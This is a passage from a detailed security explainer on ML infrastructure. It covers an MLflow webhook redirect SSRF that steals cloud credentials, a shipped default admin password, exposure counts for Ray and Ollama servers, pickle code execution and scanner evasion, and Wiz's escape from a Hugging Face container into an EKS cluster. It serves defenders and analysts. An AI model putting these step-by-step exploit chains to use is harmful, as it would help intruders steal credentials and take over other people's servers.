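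The test function is well suited to server-side request forgery because the stranger can read the reply. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes an early form of the problem, when MLflow didn't check a webhook's address at all. In version 3.10.0, MLflow's developers added a check that accepted only HTTPS addresses, looked up the hostname's IP address and rejected the webhook if that IP address was internal.

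CVE-2026-64849 is a way around this check. MLflow's advisory, which Endor Labs' *MLflow* reproduces, sets out the attack:

1. The attacker sets up an ordinary public website and creates a webhook that points to it. MLflow checks the address and accepts it.
2. The attacker starts the test, and MLflow sends its sample message to the website.
3. The website answers with a redirect, a standard instruction to look for a page at another address. The attacker has chosen the address of the cloud's metadata service.
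4. MLflow follows the redirect without checking the new address. The metadata service replies because the request came from the machine it serves.
5. MLflow shows the attacker the reply as the result of the test.

If the machine has an IAM role, the attacker can get the role's temporary keys in this way and no longer needs MLflow. The redirect produces a plain request, which only the older version of Amazon's metadata service accepts. Requiring the newer version should therefore prevent this theft, but the attacker could still read from other internal services.

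The researcher who demonstrated the attack had no cloud machine to test it on, so they ran MLflow 3.13.0 with its default settings, put a made-up secret in a service on the same machine, and read it back through the webhook test. This showed that MLflow would fetch and return an internal page, which the theft depends on.

Other redirects make MLflow resend its original message to the new address instead of asking for a page. An attacker could use these to send commands to internal services, for example to shut one down. An attacker could also get past the check with DNS rebinding, because MLflow looked up the website's name once to check it and again to connect.

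### The attacks of August 2026

A researcher with the username freeman-bb reported the flaw to MLflow privately on June 12, 2026. Another, AUTHENSOR, found it independently and reported it publicly on June 26. The flaw received its CVE record on August 17. Arghire reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that the security firm watchTowr saw attacks within hours. Administrators who relied on CVE records for warnings therefore had almost no time to respond. By then, a description of the flaw had been public for more than seven weeks, which may have been more time than attackers needed.

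WatchTowr warned that attackers were using the flaw to steal cloud credentials. Its specialist Yordan Ganchev was more careful in Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), where he said the finding came from watchTowr's honeypots and described the attacks as "an attempt to extract credentials". This is good evidence that attackers were after cloud keys, but it doesn't show how many real servers lost them. Neither article names a victim.

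CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 19 and gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix it. The August version of the CVE record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), listed every version before 3.15.0 as affected and called the webhook test "unauthenticated" without mentioning the optional login. According to OpenCVE's *MLflow* (2026), later edits changed the affected range to start at 3.3.0. They also clarified that the flaw doesn't bypass the login, so a server with the login turned on still requires valid credentials for the test.

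Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw by checking the address of each connection as soon as MLflow makes it, before any data passes. A redirect opens a new connection, so MLflow now checks that too. Researchers soon found that some IPv6 addresses can contain an internal address in a form that the check didn't recognize. MLflow's developers fixed this in version 3.16.0.

### What would a login have stopped?

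MLflow is designed to let its users copy and replace models, so an open server would let strangers do the same even if it had no bugs. An update can't fix that, so a team that installed version 3.16.0 after CISA's warning but left its server open would have protected its cloud credentials but not its models.

A login would have kept strangers away from the models and the webhook test, but it would not have stopped an attacker who had stolen a colleague's password. In versions up to 3.9.0, a login also left the job and trace interfaces unprotected, so only a firewall or some other barrier in front of the server could keep strangers away from them.

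As with Ray, a private network didn't fully protect an MLflow server that had no login. Before version 3.5.0, a malicious website could use DNS rebinding to read, change or delete a private server's experiments through a user's browser. In version 3.9.0, a web page could take control of MLflow Assistant, an AI helper on the user's computer, and run commands there.

### The shipped administrator password

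When an administrator turns on MLflow's login, the server creates an administrator account with the name and password in a settings file. MLflow's developers shipped that file with the name "admin" and the password "password1234", which anyone could read in the public source code. If the administrator didn't change the password, anyone who looked it up could log in to that account.

In late April 2026, the researcher Sreejith Gopinath reported this to the maintainers along with eight other findings and rated it 9.8 out of 10. The Zero Day Initiative had already published it as a vulnerability. *The Password Was “password1234”. It Was Shipped That Way on Purpose* (Gopinath, 2026) recounts that nobody replied until an email was sent on May 8 to Databricks, the company that created MLflow. The maintainers dealt with all nine reports in 26 minutes that evening.

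They denied that the default password was a remote vulnerability. To be at risk, they wrote, "an operator must enable basic auth and skip the documented admin_password override". They also rejected the severity score, which assumed that the attacker needs no privileges, arguing that the person concerned was the administrator, not an outsider. But they agreed that MLflow should have warned people who kept the default.

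Anyscale had defended Ray in a similar way. Gopinath replied that the maintainers had confused the operator's mistake with the privileges an attacker needs. Gopinath is right about the score, because CVSS rates what the attacker must have beforehand, and a stranger who types in a published password needs no account or special rights. The maintainers are right that an operator who followed the instructions was safe, but that affects how many servers are at risk, which CVSS doesn't measure.

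The maintainers used much the same reasoning about another of Gopinath's findings, where it is more convincing. A person who starts a training project from the command line can type a setting so that the computer runs part of it as a command, but that person already controls the computer and gains nothing. The reasoning is weaker for the default password, because a stranger who logs in with it gains control of someone else's server.

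Version 3.12.0 added a startup warning if the password is still the default, but operators may not read it, just as they may not read Ray's warning about a missing token. MLflow's developers could instead have made the server generate a random secret, as Jupyter does, or refuse to start until someone chose a password.

Gopinath also showed that an intruder with the default password can create another administrator account. Changing the password later would not remove that account, so a team that ever exposed a server with the default password should also check its list of users.

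Evidence from another AI tool suggests that relying on operators to replace a default is risky. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of about 3,000 public servers running LiteLLM, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default key or required no login. The figure doesn't separate the two mistakes and can't be applied to MLflow, but an attacker who scans the whole internet needs only a small share of operators to leave the default in place.

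## How many servers are exposed, and how reliable are the counts?

Published counts of exposed Ray servers range from a few thousand to more than a million, and none measures how many a stranger could take over. Most of the counts come from search engines for internet-connected machines, such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA, which count records that match a description of the software. Researchers need further tests to find out how many records belong to working servers and how many of those servers lack a login.

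### How scanners recognize a product

A scanner first tries to open connections to many addresses and ports. An accepted connection shows only that something is listening, so the scanner then sends a request meant for a particular kind of program and stores the reply. A web server replies with a page and headers, which often reveal the product. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched FOFA for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, by its name in the headers and its usual port, 11434. For Jupyter, they searched for pages containing the words "Jupyter Notebook", which would also match a tutorial about Jupyter.

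Scanners miss some servers. Censys scans about 200 common ports every day but needs nine months to try every port at every address (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, *Censys*, 2025). It predicts where other services might be, but a Ray dashboard on an unusual port could still go unindexed for a long time.

Search engines that scan the internet also list servers that no longer exist, because a record can remain after a cloud machine is shut down. Censys removes a record 72 hours after a service stops responding, while ZoomEye had some records more than three years old. To measure how many listings were out of date, Durumeric and colleagues looked up 10,000 random addresses in several search engines and tried to reach every service listed for them.

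| Search engine | Services listed | Still reachable | Not duplicates | Estimated live services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 100% | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 100% | 550 million |
| FOFA | 3.1 billion | 20% | 65% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 99% | 346 million |

The researchers work for Censys, and engines score better on their test if they remove old records quickly, which is Censys's policy. But the engines with the freshest records were also the most accurate, which is consistent with old records causing most of the errors.

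Some machines also imitate services they don't run. In a separate scan, Durumeric and colleagues found a small number of machines that gave nearly identical replies on more than 20 ports. In scans of every port, these fake services outnumber the real ones. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 supposed AI services under one domain name, all on two IP addresses. They took this as a sign of mass deployment from a template, but a machine that imitates many products could produce the same records.

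### From a matching record to a break-in

Reports often confuse four numbers that can differ greatly: records that match a product's signature, real servers running the product, open servers and compromised servers. In their 2023 study of Docker, Kubernetes and related tools, Spahn and colleagues found about 301 million machines that accepted connections on one of the ports these tools use. Shodan listed 707,134 machines running the tools themselves. When the researchers sent their own requests, they could confirm only about 21,000 open servers.

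The open share also varied greatly between products. Shodan listed 615,474 of the central servers that control Kubernetes clusters, and the researchers confirmed that 612 were open. It listed 84,096 instances of the kubelet, the agent on each node, and they confirmed 17,031 open ones. The researchers also tested machines from their own scan, so the confirmed counts can't be read as exact percentages of Shodan's totals, but the difference shows that it is risky to apply one product's open share to another.

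A scan usually can't show whether someone has already broken in. Ray is an exception, because an open dashboard displays the jobs that earlier visitors submitted.

Far fewer Jupyter servers are open to attackers than are exposed to the internet. SecurityWeek's article on sports piracy reported that Shodan showed roughly 15,000 exposed Jupyter servers and that about 1% of them, or about 150, allowed remote code execution. An earlier Dark Reading article, *Data Scientists, Watch Out*, reported that fewer than 1% of approximately 10,000 servers were open, or fewer than 100. Calling all 15,000 servers vulnerable would therefore overstate the number by a factor of about 100, though a break-in at any of the open ones could be serious for its owner.

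Hou and colleagues found more matches but no sign of more open servers. FOFA listed 24,531 matches for Jupyter servers in April 2025. The researchers sent requests to a sample of 379, and 53 replied. The only requests that succeeded were of a kind that typically returns the version number. Every attempt to reach files or running notebooks failed. If 1% of FOFA's records had been open servers, the sample should have included about four. Finding none could be chance, but the open share may well have been below 1%, since many records were probably for servers that had gone offline or pages that only mentioned Jupyter.

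### Why is Ray so hard to count?

The 1% figure for Jupyter can't be applied to Ray, which had no login for years and then added one that was off by default. A real Ray dashboard on the internet was therefore usually open unless its owner had put a proxy with a login in front of it. The main uncertainty in the Ray counts is how many of the servers were real.

In their November 2025 report on ShadowRay 2.0, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed servers at more than 230,000 in one passage and over 200,000 in another. They acknowledged that some were honeypots and that they had confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised, but didn't say how large that portion was, so the total can't be used as a count of open servers, much less of victims.

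Their account of the growth is also inconsistent. A chart caption crediting Shodan describes a "10x increase" to more than 200,000, which implies about 20,000 beforehand. The text gives the earlier number as a "few thousand", which would mean growth of perhaps 50 times. A second chart starts in April 2024, after the first campaign became public, so the caption may use a later starting point than the text. Some of the growth could also have come from decoy Ray servers, which researchers had a reason to set up after the first campaign.

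Such numbers can become more alarming when people repeat them. In August 2026, when CISA warned about the browser flaw in Ray, a social-media post described 200,000 clusters as "open to pre-auth RCE", meaning that strangers could run code on them without logging in. The post treated exposed servers as open to attack and linked them to a different flaw.

That same week the social-media account fofabot posted that a FOFA search for Ray's dashboard returned more than a million results. Each result is a record in FOFA's index that matched its signature for the dashboard. If Durumeric and colleagues' overall rates for FOFA applied to Ray, about 130,000 of a million records would be distinct services that were still running. This estimate is rough because the rates cover every kind of service and could be far off for one product. The 130,000 could also include honeypots and dashboards that require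 a login.

The million results don't show that Ray's exposure more than quadrupled after November 2025, because the earlier count came from Shodan, which keeps its records differently. They also don't measure how many people the browser flaw put at risk, because the flaw also affected Ray on private laptops, which no scanner can find, and many servers in the index may have been running a version with the fix.

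The choice of signature can change a count just as much. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues found only 365 matches on FOFA for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that makes models available to other programs. They searched for "Ray Serve" in the page title and for port 8000. That search would miss a dashboard on port 8265, so the 365 can't be used as a baseline for the million.

### Ollama, counted every day for a year

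Researchers have measured Ollama's exposure much more carefully. Ollama ships without a login. It listens only on the loopback address when installed directly, but on every interface when run with its usual Docker instructions.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned port 11434 across the whole IPv4 internet every day from February 14, 2025, to February 13, 2026, except for three days when the collection failed. They counted a machine only if it gave a valid Ollama reply, and then asked it for its list of models. A server that returns the list to a stranger is at least partly open.

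The study found 10,473 servers on the first day, a peak of 16,821 on April 25 and 16,059 on the last day. Over the year it recorded 152,137 different addresses, of which 26.4% appeared on only one day and half appeared on five days or fewer. The same data can therefore give a count of about 16,000 or 152,000, depending on whether it covers a day or the year. The yearly figure probably counts some servers several times, because a cloud machine can get a new address when its owner restarts it.

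On April 20, 2025, five days before the peak, Hou and colleagues counted 155,423 Ollama services on FOFA, more than nine times the highest number that Xu and colleagues found on any day. Old records alone can't explain the difference, because 309 of the 384 services that Hou and colleagues sampled (about 80%) replied to at least one request, far above the 20% that Durumeric and colleagues estimated for FOFA as a whole.

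Differences in ports may explain much of the rest. Hou and colleagues reported just over 32,000 unencrypted services on port 11434, and Ollama doesn't encrypt connections by itself. Many of their 155,423 matches may therefore have been on other ports, which Xu and colleagues didn't scan. Those matches could have included both real servers and imitations. The daily scan is the better source for live servers on the usual port, because the researchers contacted each machine on the day they counted it.

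The share of servers running vulnerable software can fall even when few owners update. After Ollama's developers fixed a flaw in version 0.12.4, the share of servers on older versions fell from about 61% to 41% in two months. When Xu and colleagues used daily scans to follow individual addresses for five flaws, they found that at most 2.9% of addresses running an old version later ran a fixed one. The shares fell mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. The true update rate could be higher, because some owners may have updated by replacing the whole machine, which would look like a departure.

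Xu and colleagues warn against applying the Ollama figures directly to other model-serving software, which may have different defaults. MLflow was not among the 15 products that Hou and colleagues counted.

### How soon do attackers arrive?

Spahn and colleagues' 2023 honeypot ran real container software, so intruders could take over the machine. It drew attackers within minutes and collected 94 days of attack data. Hammouchi and Lenzini took a more cautious approach in *InferD* (2026). Their decoys imitated machine-learning software, including Jupyter, MLflow, Ollama and LiteLLM, with prepared replies and never ran anything a visitor sent. The first probes arrived within hours.

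Over eight weeks between May and July 2026, the decoys received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most of these requests were no worse than reconnaissance. About 71% of the addresses sent a single request, and many belonged to well-known scanning services. Nearly two-thirds of the requests were for a list of models or a front page. The LiteLLM decoy received 601 requests containing hidden attack code, all from three addresses. On a real server, the code would have searched for cloud credentials and API keys. Because it would have returned them in the reply to the attacker's request, a firewall watching for new outgoing connections would not have detected the theft.

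A count of "attacks" could therefore be 24,192, 601 or three. Hammouchi and Lenzini observed one machine for a short period, so they make no claims about the wider internet, but their results are a reason to be cautious about larger totals. eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions* reports data from the security firm GreyNoise, in which two addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions in eleven days. Those sessions tested which language models were reachable, so most of the total came from one search for misconfigured servers.

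Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes what intruders did on decoys running LiteLLM, Langflow and similar tools, but gives no attack counts. Some intruders installed cryptocurrency miners, and others read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, where a search of the disk would not find it. Wiz advises defenders to treat "unauthenticated on the internet" as "compromised". That is a sensible precaution for an owner who can't tell what a visitor took, but applying it to a scan would count every open server as compromised.

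The search engines used to count exposed servers also help attackers choose targets. In an experiment in *Cloud Watching* (2023), researchers let Censys and Shodan list some decoy services but not others. The listed web services received 7.3 times as much malicious traffic per hour as the unlisted ones. The counts leave out servers that the search engines miss, but those servers are probably also less likely to be attacked.

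## Why can loading a model run code?

Loading a model can run code because many model files contain both the model's numbers and instructions for rebuilding it. In the pickle format, an instruction can name almost any function on the machine loading the file, and Python calls that function during loading. This is how a replacement model in an MLflow registry could run commands on the machine that loads it, and the same can happen to anyone who loads a stranger's model from a public hub.

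### How pickle rebuilds an object

A trained model consists mostly of weights, arranged in grids called tensors. Each tensor's name shows which part of the model it belongs to. The author may also keep settings, labels or training records in the same Python object. Pickle can save nearly all of this in one step, and PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, made pickle the default format for weights.

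A pickle file is a list of short instructions that Python follows in order. Some create a number or a piece of text, some fetch a function by name from the software installed on the machine, and some call that function with values the file supplies. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example in which a library saves a tensor by recording the name of a function that reads weights and the name of the file to read. On loading, Python calls the function and gets the tensor back.

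A pickle file can only name functions that already exist on the computer loading it, not define new ones. This offers little protection, because Python has a built-in function that runs text as code. An attacker can name that function in the file and supply the code for it to run.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* uses a harmless example to show that loading a file can run code. Someone saves a sentence to a file for a friend, then inserts an instruction that prints a joke. When the friend opens the file, the joke appears, followed by the original sentence, intact. In a model file, an attacker could instead insert a command that opens a reverse shell, and the model could still work normally afterward.

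Researchers have warned about this risk since 2011, but no patch can remove it, because pickle is designed to call functions. Python's documentation tells users not to open pickle files from sources they don't trust.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other formats, including H5 and ONNX, into which an attacker could insert code. Kellas and colleagues consider ONNX open to abuse only in specific settings and know of no real attacks through it. Almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face use pickle.

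### What can a scanner catch?

Hugging Face scans every file users upload. Its pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without following them, extracts the names of the functions the file would fetch, and checks them against lists of safe and unsafe names. The website shows the names next to the file and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face also uses two general malware services and model scanners from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI.

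The pickle scanner also flags harmless models. One of these, a language model for the flair library, has more than a million downloads. To establish that it was safe, Kellas and colleagues had to review its instructions and then read flair's source code, which few users would do. Code inside model weights is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains, so JFrog built its scanner to reduce such false alarms.

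An attacker can evade a list of forbidden functions by finding a harmful function that isn't on it. Python has a huge number of add-on packages, many of which can run commands, so no list is complete. An attacker can also make an innocent-looking file that loads a harmful one, or a file that Python can read but the scanner can't.

The last method appeared on Hugging Face in early 2025. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two models that opened reverse shells but carried no warning, and called the technique nullifAI. The attacker had not used PyTorch's usual compression format, which probably kept the scanner from opening the files. The pickle data inside was also broken, and the malicious instructions came before the damaged part.

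The company's researchers tested the effect of the damage with their own harmless files. The scanner flagged an intact file that called a dangerous function. When they damaged the same file near its end, the scanner reported an error but no danger. Python also stopped with an error when it loaded the damaged file, but only after running the code. The scanner checked that the whole file was valid before looking for threats, while Python carried out each instruction as it read it.

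ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed its scanner to find threats in broken files. ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner, but its test is simple to repeat, and Hugging Face's change supports the finding. The danger to users was probably small, because PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't read the models' unusual compression, and ReversingLabs thought the models looked like trials of a new method.

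*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested scanners by adding malicious instructions to 1,000 harmless models in three ways. PickleScan and ModelScan, which rely on lists of forbidden functions, flagged none of the 3,000 resulting files. Fickling, a stricter scanner, flagged all of them, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models (94%), so users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

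The researchers designed their files to avoid the lists, so the zero scores don't mean that these scanners miss most malicious models in circulation. They also uploaded samples to Hugging Face, where the pickle scanner flagged two of the three kinds and the other four scanners flagged none.

The third kind got past all five because the model called only a function that scanners trust. The attack works only if the victim first installs a package that replaces that function with a tampered version. Installing that package already puts hostile code on the machine, so the method mainly helps the attacker hide. Of the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories, only 31 contained the usual file that lists packages to install.

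### Restricted loading in PyTorch

A restricted loader calls only the functions on a permitted list and rejects any others. PyTorch added one in version 1.13, in 2022. It still reads pickle files, but its list includes only the functions needed to rebuild tensors and a few related objects. At first, programmers had to turn it on themselves.

The developers made the restricted loader the default in test builds in November 2024, and the change reached ordinary users with version 2.6, which Weekly Project News dates to January 29, 2025. *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement by mikaylagawarecki, cites an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance who attacked model training on a large cluster by inserting malicious code into checkpoints, the copies of a model that a team saves during training. A restricted loader checks files from any source, including those that stay within a company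 and never reach a public hub's scanner.

Restricted loading also blocks some harmless models. A file that contains only ordinary tensors still loads, but one that contains a complete model object does not, unless the user turns the restriction off. Some other files load if the user adds the functions they need to the permitted list, but the user has to judge whether those functions are safe.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that PyTorch's default list does not permit. Users downloaded models from those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month. Many of these users may never see an error, because some libraries turn the restriction off for them. Flair did this to keep its models working, which meant that a Flair user could have the newest PyTorch and still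 load pickle files without protection.

PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, is designed to avoid this conflict. It reads a library's source code, works out which functions that library's models should need, and permits only those. The researchers compared it with PyTorch's loader and two scanners, using 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or refused, of 252 |
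|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch restricted loading | Permits one fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permits a separate list for each library | 0 | 51 |

The scanners missed some attacks, while the loaders stopped every attack but refused many harmless models. The figure of 95 would be too high for models in general, because the researchers looked for libraries that add their own kinds of object. Pradhan and colleagues found that PyTorch's loader refused only 54 of 3,000 popular text-generation models. ModelTracer also did much better in their test, catching 2,681 of 3,000 malicious files. It monitors for signs such as new programs and network connections, which the attacks in that test commonly produced, but not for file reads or changes.

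The table does not show that the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze them. PickleBall also cannot rule out an attack that combines permitted functions in a harmful way, though the researchers knew of no such attack.

PyTorch's loader has had security flaws of its own. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one that let a malicious file run code in version 2.5.1 and earlier, even with the restriction turned on. According to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation had described loading with the restriction on as safe. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made the restriction the default, almost three months before the CVE record appeared.

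OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a second flaw, which let a specially made file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed it. Both flaws were programming errors that an update could remove, unlike pickle's ability to call functions.

### A format without instructions

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file starts with a header that describes each tensor, including its name and shape, and the rest is raw numbers. The format has no instruction that an attacker could use to call a function. A bug in the software that reads the file could still be dangerous, but the simple format leaves less room for bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits has audited safetensors.

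That simplicity also makes safetensors less flexible. A library that uses its own Python objects with the weights has to save them separately or rebuild them in code, which helps explain why some libraries have kept pickle.

Safetensors has nevertheless become the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face. It moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), its developers are working with PyTorch's so that PyTorch itself may use it to save models. *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026) reports that Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, removed the option to save models as pickle in version 5.0.0. This reduces the number of new pickle files but doesn't affect existing ones.

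Repositories that switch to safetensors often keep a pickle copy for older programs. Adapting a model can also reintroduce pickle. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 released them in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of all three with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings.

A safe format also doesn't show whether someone has changed the model's numbers. The altered fraud model in the MLflow example could have been a safetensors file and still have approved the attacker's payments.

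### Code that arrives beside the weights

A model's weights need a program to use them, and many repositories supply that program too. One PyTorch function downloads a model together with its code. According to NewReleases' *pypi torch 2.11.0*, the function used to run code from untrusted repositories after only a warning, but from version 2.11 it asks the user to confirm first. The format of the weights doesn't affect this risk, because the function runs the accompanying code directly.

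Containers are designed to run code. A container's author writes a Dockerfile, a text file of steps for building the container image. Some of these steps are commands that run while the platform builds the image, and another command runs each time the container starts. A customer who supplies a Dockerfile can therefore run code at both stages, perhaps on two systems with different protections. Wiz, a cloud-security company, ran code at both stages in its research on Hugging Face Spaces.

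Replicate's customers also write the Python functions that load their model and answer requests. Even if a platform required safetensors for the weights in such an upload, or scanned them, an attacker could put the malicious code in the Python file. A host that accepts containers runs strangers' code by design, so its safety depends on what that code can reach.

### Pickle over an open connection

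LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics software, lets a robot send its sensor data to a separate server, where a model chooses the robot's next action. The robot and server exchanged these messages as pickle data over a connection with no login or encryption.

Anyone who could reach the server could send it a message containing malicious code, which the server would run while unpacking the message. The robot's side had the same weakness. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and lists versions through 0.5.1 as affected. Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists versions before 0.6.0, which suggests that 0.6.0 contains a fix.

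Hugging Face's scanners could not have stopped this attack, because the attacker sent the malicious data straight to the server. Requiring a login would have kept strangers out, and a data-only message format would have stopped anyone, logged in or not, from running code this way. Hugging Face created safetensors but still shipped pickle in its own LeRobot software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that LeRobot had nearly 24,000 GitHub stars, which indicate interest but not how many servers were exposed.

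### How common are pickle files and malicious models?

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained pickle files, and these repositories had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also had a safetensors copy, and download totals do not show which copy people used. The other 400 million or so were from repositories with pickle but no safetensors copy, so they are a more conservative estimate of pickle use. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle.

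The count is from before Transformers stopped saving pickle files, so the share among newer models may be lower. But downloads of pickle repositories were still growing when the study ended, more than two years after safetensors appeared.

Known malicious models are much rarer. Pradhan and colleagues cite one earlier search that found 91 in about 760,000 models (about 12 per 100,000) and another that found 14 in 12,793 (about 109 per 100,000). The searches used different detectors and samples, so the difference in rates doesn't show that attacks became more common.

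Neither rate is a reliable estimate of the danger to users. Detectors miss some malicious models, which makes the counts too low, but some of the models they find are demonstrations that researchers uploaded without targeting anyone. The harm also depends on downloads, since one malicious copy of a popular model could do more damage than dozens that nobody downloads.

### Hugging Face's middle course

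When Wiz published its research in 2024, Hugging Face explained its policy on pickle. It had chosen to allow the format "for now", reduce the risk with scanning, warnings and documentation, and promote safetensors as the alternative. The other options it saw were to ban pickle or do nothing about it.

Hugging Face decided not to ban pickle mainly because the machine-learning community still used it often, many of the uses were low-risk or for testing, and, in the company's view, people should be able to use the tools they chose. A ban would also have made many popular models unavailable until someone converted them. Hugging Face acknowledged that its middle course burdened its engineers, and complained that other open-source projects and large technology companies had done little to help solve the problem. It said it might stop supporting pickle, perhaps soon.

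Hugging Face has made safetensors the default, but it still accepted pickle in mid-2026, when Pradhan and colleagues reported uploading malicious pickle models to test the site's scanners. Its online documentation still said in July 2026 that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon", but this is poor evidence of current plans because the same page describes safetensors as an experiment.

Wiz found that the policy at the time let a user upload a pickle model and run it on Hugging Face's own machines even after Hugging Face's scanner had marked it as dangerous. The warning could help someone decide whether to download the model, but it could not protect the platform from the uploader, who already knew the model was malicious.

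Hugging Face could have hosted flagged models without running them, which would have stopped the crudest attacks, but not a model that the scanner missed or a Space with malicious code in its Dockerfile. The company said it had also separated and strengthened the systems that run models. It needed those barriers because Wiz's researchers had uploaded a malicious pickle model and got beyond the container that ran it.

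## How did a malicious model get beyond its container on Hugging Face?

Code in a malicious model got beyond its container by requesting the cloud credentials of the machine it ran on and using them to enter the Kubernetes cluster. Researchers at Wiz published this attack in April 2024, along with a second that used a customer's Dockerfile to reach a store of container images that many customers shared. Both attacks relied on permissions that were too broad, and neither, as the researchers describe it, used a flaw in the Linux kernel.

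### A copy of GPT-2 that took commands

The first target was Hugging Face's Inference API, which lets visitors try out a model from its web page. Any user could upload a model, and Hugging Face would supply the machine and software to run it. The researchers copied GPT-2, an older language model, because it came with the configuration files that tell Hugging Face how to run it. They changed the pickle file so that loading it would open a reverse shell, then uploaded the result as a private model. When they sent the model a request, Hugging Face loaded it and the shell opened.

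The researchers then built a more convenient version, whose code altered some of the functions that handled the model's output. It answered ordinary questions as GPT-2 would, but if a request contained a keyword they had chosen, it ran a command and returned the result as the model's answer. A firewall that blocked outgoing connections would have stopped the reverse shell but not this version, because the commands and results traveled in ordinary requests and responses.

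Hugging Face's policy of running pickle models, even flagged ones, made this step possible. Loading only safetensors files would have stopped this model. Every later step depended on what code in the container could reach, regardless of how that code got there.

### From the pod to the cluster

The researchers were now in a pod on EKS, Amazon's service for running Kubernetes. They checked a list of common EKS weaknesses from their earlier research and found that the pod could reach its node's metadata service. The metadata service gave them temporary keys for the node's IAM role.

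The keys were for Amazon's cloud, while Kubernetes has its own system of permissions. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* explains how EKS connects the two:

1. Someone with the keys signs a request that asks Amazon to identify the keys' owner. They put the signed request into a token and send it to the cluster.
2. The cluster forwards the signed request to Amazon, which replies with the name of the role.
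3. The cluster looks up the role to find its Kubernetes permissions. By default, it treats anyone with the node's role as a node.

The token lasts 15 minutes, but anyone with working keys can make another. An operator can't simply remove the node's role from the cluster's list, because the node uses that role to join the cluster. The practical way to stop the attack is to act one step earlier and block pods from reaching the metadata service.

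The token also has to include the right cluster name. The researchers made a few guesses based on the role's name, but none worked. They then noticed that the role could list the account's virtual machines, another default permission, and that the machines' labels included the cluster's name. Removing that permission might have delayed them, but keeping a cluster's name secret is not a reliable defense.

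The researchers used the new token to list the cluster's pods, look up which secrets belonged to their own pod and obtain secrets from Kubernetes. A node must read the secrets of the pods it runs to pass them to the containers. SCHUTZWERK's *Breaking Namespace Isolation on EKS via AWS Authentication Design* (2026) shows that someone using the node's identity can read the secrets of every pod on that node, even if the pods belong to different teams.

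An operator can limit the damage by choosing which pods share a node. If Hugging Face had run each customer's models on separate nodes, a stolen node identity would have exposed fewer secrets, though it could still have exposed those of Hugging Face's own pods on that node. This protection is weaker if the attacker can run code on many nodes. In the security firm's example, a developer places a pod on every node and repeats the theft on each. A Hugging Face customer might have tried something similar by uploading many models, but Wiz does not report an attempt.

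Datadog Security Labs' *Attacking and securing cloud identities in managed Kubernetes part 1* (2023) had described this method eleven months earlier, and Wiz had used it in a public hacking competition before the research on Hugging Face. The Datadog article also showed that a node can create a login token for any pod running on it. In the article's demonstration, one of those pods had administrator rights, so the stolen node identity led to control of the entire cluster.

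### How the hop limit works

Wiz recommended that Hugging Face use IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, with a hop limit. The limit uses a counter that every internet packet carries. Each machine that forwards the packet lowers the counter by one, and a machine discards the packet when the counter reaches zero.

AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* defines the hop limit as the number of hops, from 1 to 64, that the reply carrying IMDSv2's session token may make. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches a program running directly on the node. A pod normally has its own network namespace, so the node has to forward the reply to it. That counts as a second hop, so the pod doesn't receive the token even though its request reaches the metadata service.

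The limit protects the keys only if the administrator also turns off the older version of the service, which gives out the keys without a token. According to Amazon's user guide, quoted in an answer on its forum AWS re:Post, Amazon's own programming tools retry if they get no reply to a token request, then fall back to the older version. An attacker can use the older version directly. SCHUTZWERK is therefore wrong that the hop limit works the same way for both versions, although the settings it recommends do turn the older one off.

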